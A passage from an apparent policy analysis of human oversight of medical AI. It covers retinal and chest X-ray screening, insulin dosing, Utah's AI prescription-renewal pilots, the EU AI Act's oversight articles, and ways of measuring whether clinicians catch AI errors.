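IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, has since helped get more patients screened. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an AI examination at their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, all of the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of the referral group. But only 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye specialist and, as with hospital alerts, an accurate result does not help patients who never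 get treatment.

Accuracy in a trial also doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. Lee and colleagues (2021) tested seven retinal-screening algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans and found sensitivities ranging from 51.0 to 85.9 percent. The researchers did not reveal which company's product had which result, so the figures are a reason for caution about this type of software but don't measure IDx-DR's accuracy.

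People still do much of the work around the AI. Before the test, staff have to exclude patients it doesn't suit, such as those with persistent vision loss or earlier eye treatment, and take usable photographs. Afterward, a clinician explains the result and arranges the referral, and an eye specialist makes the full diagnosis and treats the patient. A negative result does not rule out other eye diseases, so someone has to listen when a patient reports new symptoms.

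### Clearing normal chest X-rays in Europe

In 2022, Oxipit's ChestLink received the European CE mark, which allowed it to be sold for reporting some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports only X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI tool on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Experienced chest radiologists reviewed the images to set the reference standard. The AI flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1 percent) and 445 of the 446 with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3 percent of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5 percent of the critical ones.

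The AI achieved such high sensitivity by clearing very few X-rays. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, saving radiologists about 8 percent of all readings. It would also have cleared ten abnormal ones, about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared. If radiologists had read all 130 cleared X-rays and found abnormalities at their usual rate, they would have caught about seven of the ten. They might have caught fewer, since X-rays the AI misses may be harder to read than average, and some of the abnormalities were minor.

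The study estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the X-rays, but it did not follow patients whose X-rays went unread. It supports removing the radiologist from a small group of easy cases, provided hospitals keep checking a sample.

Two recent US programs for chest X-rays, from Cognita and Aidoc, draft preliminary findings for a radiologist to review, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In 2026 the FDA gave both programs its "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale.

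### Insulin doses within a clinician's limits

The insulin-dosing program UpDoc and Utah's prescription pilot concern treatment rather than diagnosis, but they show how regulators can limit human oversight or withdraw it in stages. UpDoc gives instructions directly to patients, and under FDA's guidance that alone makes it a device, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals.

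The clinician contributes mainly by setting limits before the software acts. For example, a physician might allow the software to change a patient's daily dose by at most two units at a time, never exceed 40 units, and stop if blood sugar falls below a set level. This oversight would limit the harm an error could do before the next reading, even if nobody was watching. But fixed limits won't reveal that the patient has stopped eating or is entering false readings, so the software must prompt the patient for this information or the patient must volunteer it.

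Physicians who later founded UpDoc tested a voice assistant for insulin dosing at Stanford. Nayak and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to the assistant or usual care for eight weeks. Those with the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach their optimal dose, while more than half of the usual-care group had not reached it after 56 days. The trial was far too small to detect rare dosing errors. It also tested the assistant and the physician's limits together, so it does not show how much the limits contributed.

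### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a 12-month pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic handles renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI checks the earlier prescription, asks the patient about side effects and changes in health, and then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

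The plan reduces human review in stages. According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterward. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers. But Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, after which the AI works autonomously in that class.

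The patient-based version is more likely to be right, because the more detailed accounts of the phases give it. It is also much less demanding. If each patient renewed one drug, 250 patients would provide an average of 1.3 renewals for each of the 192 drugs, too few to reveal a problem specific to one drug.

Even a perfect record over those patients would be weak evidence about rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, the chance of seeing no such case would be 78 percent after 250 patients with one renewal each, and still 29 percent after 1,250.

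In May, the state published results from the first five months. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest to a physician. The table gives the reported percentages as cases per 1,000.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, wanting more information, such as a laboratory result |
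| Refer to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, considering the AI too cautious |

If the AI had acted alone, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would have led to a renewal that the physician wanted to investigate first. Many of those renewals may have been harmless, so this is not an injury rate. When the AI instead holds back a renewal that the physician would have approved, the review takes the physician's time and may delay the refill.

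Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians supplied the data. Those physicians also judged each renewal using information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might also have approved the renewal without knowing about the symptom. Utah has started an independent review, which would be most useful if the reviewers contacted some patients directly. The results include no comparison with ordinary renewals, which busy physicians may approve with little checking.

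On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had not known about the agreement beforehand and recommended suspending the program. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in its reply that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the risk after the review ends. The state kept the program but dropped two drugs from the list. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

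As of October 2026, a physician still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended (Origo, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026). The pilot therefore has not yet produced results from autonomous operation.

Utah has since approved other pilots. Nolla Health's AI began prescribing eight acne creams and gels on October 5. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, then reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterward, in weekly batches. After that, a physician checks at least 10 percent of prescriptions once a month. August AI, which will refill prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will plan pelvic-floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

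The early reviews happen in advance, so they can stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient. The later monthly check of 10 percent of prescriptions misses about nine in ten errors and finds the rest after the patient may have started the drug. It can still reveal a rise in the AI's error rate if errors are common enough. If one prescription in 1,000 contained a serious error, a random check of 50 would include at least one such error only about 5 percent of the time.

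### Measured performance or a responsible clinician

IDx-DR shows the main advantage of approving software by measured performance. Before the software went on sale, the FDA knew roughly how often it missed disease and how often it could not give an answer. That evidence does not depend on physicians staying attentive as they check many results. This approach works best for a narrow task with a reliable reference standard, such as deciding whether a retina shows more than mild damage.

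Trials work less well for a program that answers almost any medical question, since no trial can include every disease, combination of drugs and way of describing a symptom. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. The paper sets no new requirements, but according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering evaluating the devices' competence somewhat as medical authorities evaluate physicians, with benchmark tests followed by clinical studies. The required evidence would depend on the device's use and risk, including how independently it acts and how much harm an error could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty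 before approval and rely more on monitoring afterward.

Relying on a clinician is easier to justify when the software does something simple and easy to check. A full trial of every program that displays a guideline would be expensive and would delay useful updates. Clinicians can also use information the software lacks. A physician who sees that a patient is confused may realize that the patient's answers about side effects are unreliable, while an AI that only reads those answers may not detect this. The argument is weaker if the clinician sees only the AI's summary or has too many patients to notice the unusual one.

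A named clinician also gives an injured patient someone to hold accountable. But Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes them, which could create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The company can be held accountable instead. IT Brief UK reports that Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said "we will take the risk". Insurance can compensate a patient and may give the company a financial reason to prevent errors, but it does not prove that the AI is safe.

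Regulators could also combine the two approaches by measuring how the clinician and the software perform together. For exempt software, FDA could ask for a test with planted errors whenever the clinician's review is supposed to prevent serious harm. For autonomous software, it could require the developer to compare results with and without a clinician before removing the review. In Utah's early data, physicians wanted more information before renewing a prescription in 65 of every 1,000 cases. Following up those patients would show whether the extra checks prevented harm or only delayed their medication.

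## The EU AI Act's attempt to define effective oversight

In the United States, some software avoids device regulation because a clinician can review its reasoning. The EU AI Act instead requires high-risk AI to have human oversight and also to meet its other requirements, including those on accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do. The article will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and it does not apply directly to cars.

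### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full. Article 14 lists five abilities, shown here with examples from breast screening.

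| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the AI may perform differently on another make of mammography machine |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that an unmarked scan can still show cancer |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 10 means the riskiest tenth of scans, not certain cancer |
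| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Recall a woman whom the AI rated low-risk |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch off the AI after a faulty update |

An inspector can check much of what the last two clauses require by trying the controls. The first three are harder to inspect because they concern what a person knows and keeps in mind. The provider only has to "enable" these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no minimum for the share of system errors that overseers must catch and no maximum for the share of correct outputs they may wrongly override.

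A stop button's usefulness also depends on having enough staff to take over from the AI. A clinic that had cut its radiology staff because AI reduced the number of scans they had to read could switch off a faulty system at once, but might not have enough radiologists to read the scans without it.

The Act's strictest check, in Article 14(5), applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a public place. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule does not cover diagnosis, so the Act would not stop a breast-screening program from using one radiologist per scan.

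### Who has to make oversight work

Article 26 covers deployers, the organizations that use the system, such as hospitals. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider designs the override control, but the hospital must employ someone who knows when to use it and is allowed to.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division is a poor match for the causes of automation bias. The Act mentions the bias only among the provider's duties. The provider controls the screen design and instructions, but the hospital controls workload, staffing and working conditions, which also affect how readily people follow a machine. A vendor could explain automation bias well to a radiologist whose hospital then gives her too little time to examine each scan. Laux and Ruschemeier think Articles 14 and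 26 can plausibly be read together to require deployers to address the causes they control as well. The Act does not state this outright, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

People may also have formal authority to override a system without feeling free to use it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out that they may hesitate because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. A hospital that requires a written justification for every override, but none for accepting the system's output, would encourage this hesitation. It could satisfy a literal reading of Article 26 and still reduce the share of the system's errors that its staff catch.

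### What applies to cars and medical devices now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules but left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Whether those articles apply to a product depends on which half of the Act's Annex I lists the law governing that product.

| | Cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Place in Annex I | Section B | Section A |
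| Articles 14 and 26 | Do not apply directly | Apply to high-risk devices from 2 August 2028 |
| What binds now | Vehicle-approval law, including the UN rules on attention and takeover | Device law and the Act's duty to support AI literacy |

Lawmakers put vehicles in Section B because vehicle law already had its own technical rules and approval authorities. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in these products, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and amendments to other laws. The amendments to vehicle law have applied since 27 July 2026. They require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules, which is weaker than applying Article 14 to carmakers. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, anticipate that such sector laws will adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". The amendment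 sets a deadline of 2 August 2028 for adopting them for machinery, but none for cars.

Medical devices stayed in Section A against their manufacturers' wishes. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, says it had wanted the high-risk requirements built into device law, with a single route to compliance. Industrial machinery was given a similar exemption after pressure from Germany. A device containing AI is high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Diagnostic software generally needs such an assessment.

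By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where medical device law and similar laws already give equivalent protection, so that particular duties under the AI Act can be limited. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it could reduce a software company's duties under Article 14 but not the hospital's duty under Article 26.

Many devices will also be exempt from the rules for years after 2028. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, though whether that includes a public hospital's diagnostic software may depend on how regulators read "public authorities". The exemption spares hospitals from replacing working software,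 but it gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to put off redesigns, including ones that would help the overseer.

Article 4, which already applies to hospitals, has become weaker. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change may affect error rates less than it seems, since physicians followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of AI training.

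Articles 14 and 26 have no measured effect on diagnostic errors because they do not yet apply to any diagnostic device. The delay gives researchers time to collect data before the duty begins. A study could record catch rates and false overrides at the same hospitals before and after August 2028, with systems covered by the old-model exemption as a comparison group. Those systems would tend to be older, and some companies will comply early, so the study would need to adjust for both. It would still be closer to a test of the legal duty than anything now available.

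### Why awareness is hard to enforce

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will read clause (b) as only a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. They think this reading is wrong because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a provider cannot know whether oversight is effective if it never checks whether its warnings work. A breach could lead to a substantial fine.

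An authority would have to prove the breach before imposing the fine. That would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and people's reports of it are unreliable. For example, the clinicians interviewed after the Beijing knee study all denied that the AI had misled them, although their diagnoses suggested it had.

An authority could instead treat biased decisions as evidence that the warnings had failed, but a single decision rarely shows bias. Taken at face value, the median figures from Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment mean that of every 100 cancers the AI missed, readers using it also missed 61, and would have missed 29 of those without it. The chance that the AI caused any one of these 61 misses is therefore 32 in 61, or about 52 percent, even though the average effect of the bias was very large.

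Proof would therefore require evidence from many decisions. Re-creating the work as an experiment after a failure would be slow and expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses. These experts could examine what overseers had learned about the bias and check the time stamps of the overseers' decisions for signs of inattention. A log showing that a physician accepted 60 reports in ten minutes would be persuasive evidence of inattention, but one showing a minute for each report would be inconclusive.

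Judging whether a decision was biased also requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software whose provider considers a selection fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's. If the software invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's and fails the test, but an overseer or a court might still consider the selection fair. In diagnosis, a biopsy or later follow-up often shows whether the patient had the disease, so the duty should be easier to enforce for breast screening than for most other uses that the Act regulates.

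The wording may also lead providers to overcorrect. A company worried about fines for automation bias could design its software to cast doubt on its own output, leading overseers to reject more correct results. The Act does not mention the opposite bias, neglect of AI advice, although this was the larger problem in the Kenyan clinics. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission could reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands. That choice is defensible, but it may conflict with the aim of reducing errors. They propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction, so that the standards would cover other biases and could change with the evidence.

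### Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that relying on them anyway gives a false sense of security and makes a flawed system look acceptable. When the system causes harm, its vendor and the agency using it can blame the overseer, who had little ability to prevent it.

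Oversight could legitimize a flawed system. Suppose a diagnostic program makes 10 harmful errors per 1,000 patients, and its maker assumes that physicians will catch 80 percent of them. A regulator might accept the two errors that would remain. If physicians actually catch 40 percent, six remain, three times as many as the regulator accepted, and a physician has signed off on each one.

The EDPS gives an example from British schools, where the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group that could reassure the public but could not protect students, because it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

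Green wrote about government algorithms, which often face no independent safety review. His criticism that human oversight legitimizes flawed systems is weaker against the AI Act, which also requires accuracy, risk management and technical documentation, and uses oversight mainly for the risks that remain after those measures. The criticism still applies if a provider relies on human overseers to catch errors at a rate nobody has measured.

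Defenders of oversight requirements can reply that an overseer who catches few errors is still useful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of effective oversight. The lowest requires a person to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The next requires the person to detect individual errors, and the highest requires the person and the AI together to outperform either alone. A radiologist who misses most subtle errors would still notice if a faulty update marked every scan as cancerous, and switching the system off would then prevent a great deal of harm. The power to switch it off is less useful when overseers do not notice a decline in the AI's performance, as in the heart-sound experiment.

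The second reply is that human oversight provides accountability. A named person can be asked to explain a decision, which is difficult to demand of software. But holding that person accountable is fair only if they had control, and the EDPS warns against using a human in the process to deflect responsibility for the system. The Act handles this better than Green's argument might suggest, because Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer. A hospital that gave a physician no time to check would therefore be in breach, though the physician could still be liable under ordinary malpractice law.

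Oversight also makes decisions easier to contest. A patient who disagrees with an AI's result can ask a physician with override power to look again, and this works even if the physician rarely catches errors unprompted. But this protects only patients who suspect a mistake. If both the AI and the radiologist miss a woman's cancer, she has no reason to complain until symptoms appear.

The best argument for keeping a person involved may be that people can handle situations the designers did not plan for. Designers have to assume certain conditions, and the EDPS gives the example of a self-driving car that depends on road markings, which may be missing or damaged. A person can recognize that the situation makes no sense and improvise. The EDPS adds that this requires enough time and a suitable interface, and that a system may not detect that it should hand over control. The benefit is hard to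 measure because a test can include only the errors its designers have thought of.

These replies justify giving people the power to intervene, but they don't show that a particular oversight arrangement reduces errors, which Green wanted agencies to demonstrate before adopting an algorithm.

### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance with Article 14, one of which is a checklist. An auditor could ask, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, and even a small company could do it. But a hospital could tick every box while its physicians missed most of the AI's errors. Langer and colleagues warn that a company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

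Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, also considers records of assignment and training a poor proxy for the ability to override. The paper is theoretical, and Bauer runs a compliance firm. Bauer cites the 45.5 percent figure from the Beijing knee study as evidence that Article 14(4)(b) cannot prevent bias, but the human check in that study reduced errors overall. A checklist would not have shown the bias or the overall reduction in errors.

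The alternative is to test overseers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. Suppose a hospital plants 200 known AI errors among routine cases, and its physicians correct 120. The estimated catch rate is 120/200, or 60 percent. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

and 1.96 times this on either side gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 53 to 67 percent. With only 20 planted errors and 12 corrections, the interval would run from about 39 to 81 percent, too wide to distinguish a weak check from a good one.

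The interval is accurate only if each error is an independent test. If ten physicians each saw 20 of the errors, some would be consistently better than others, and the results would contain less information than 200 separate tests. If the correlation between one physician's results were a modest 0.05, the interval would widen to about 51 to 69 percent. The interval also doesn't apply to physicians at another hospital, who may have different training or less time.

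The physicians may also change correct results, so a catch rate of 60 percent doesn't establish that the check is worthwhile. Suppose the 200 errors were among 10,000 cases, and the AI was right in the other 9,800.

| False-override rate | Correct results spoiled | Wrong results after the check | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49 | 129 | 71 fewer |
| 1% | 98 | 178 | 22 fewer |
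| 2% | 196 | 276 | 76 more |

The check adds as many errors as it removes when the false-override rate is about 1.2 percent (120/9,800). At 1 percent, it removes 22 more errors than it adds, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 more errors overall to 46 fewer, so even a test with 10,000 cases would leave some doubt about whether this overseer helps. The hospital should also record how serious each error is.

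The error rate in the test also matters, because frequent errors would make physicians more alert. If the hospital saved time by planting the 200 errors among 400 cases, the measured catch rate would probably be too high. At a realistic rate of one error in 50 cases, the test requires 10,000 cases, which take about 167 hours at one minute each. If the AI erred in one case in 500, the test would require 100,000 cases and nearly 1,700 hours.

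Hospitals could spread the testing over the year by planting errors in ordinary work. A department that reads 40,000 scans a year and plants one error per 200 scans would collect 200 results. The planted cases should be old scans with known outcomes, and the hospital must remove them before anyone contacts a patient. This would also test physicians under their normal workload. Physicians who have three minutes per case in a study but one minute in the clinic may perform much worse in the clinic, and a yearly average may not show a drop in performance at the end of long shifts.

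Langer and colleagues also suggest comparing oversight designs, for example two ways of explaining the AI's output. An experiment would need about 360 errors per design to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 70 percent in the share of errors caught, and more if each physician's results are correlated. Few hospitals could do this alone. Companies could run these experiments before selling the software, and hospitals could then use smaller tests to check whether the results hold for their own staff.

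Langer and colleagues favor some combination of checklists and testing, and point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat either. Regulators could sensibly use checklists for things an inspector can see, such as a working override control, and require tests where they accept a system because they expect the overseer to catch dangerous errors. A new software version should prompt another test, because it may make different errors.

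### Standards and guidance

Much of this detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standards are late, which is one reason the EU gives for postponing the high-risk rules.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body's entry for it, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives a publication date of 7 August 2026 and a comment period ending on 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A standard this general is unlikely to set a catch rate for mammography, but it could require providers to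 measure one and explain how they did it. The amended Act also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the Act and their product law together, which might eventually lead to more specific standards for medical devices.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. They are not binding, and datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that they do not explain how to comply with the requirements. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that, under the guidelines, adding a human does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. A company therefore can't avoid Article 14 by promising that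 a physician will check everything.

The Act also provides for guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, but the amended text sets no deadline. Guidance on how the Act fits with product law is due by 1 August 2027. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish a template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale. The Commission could use the template to ask providers how often overseers catch known errors and overrule correct results, which would produce comparable figures before the device rules take effect in 2028.
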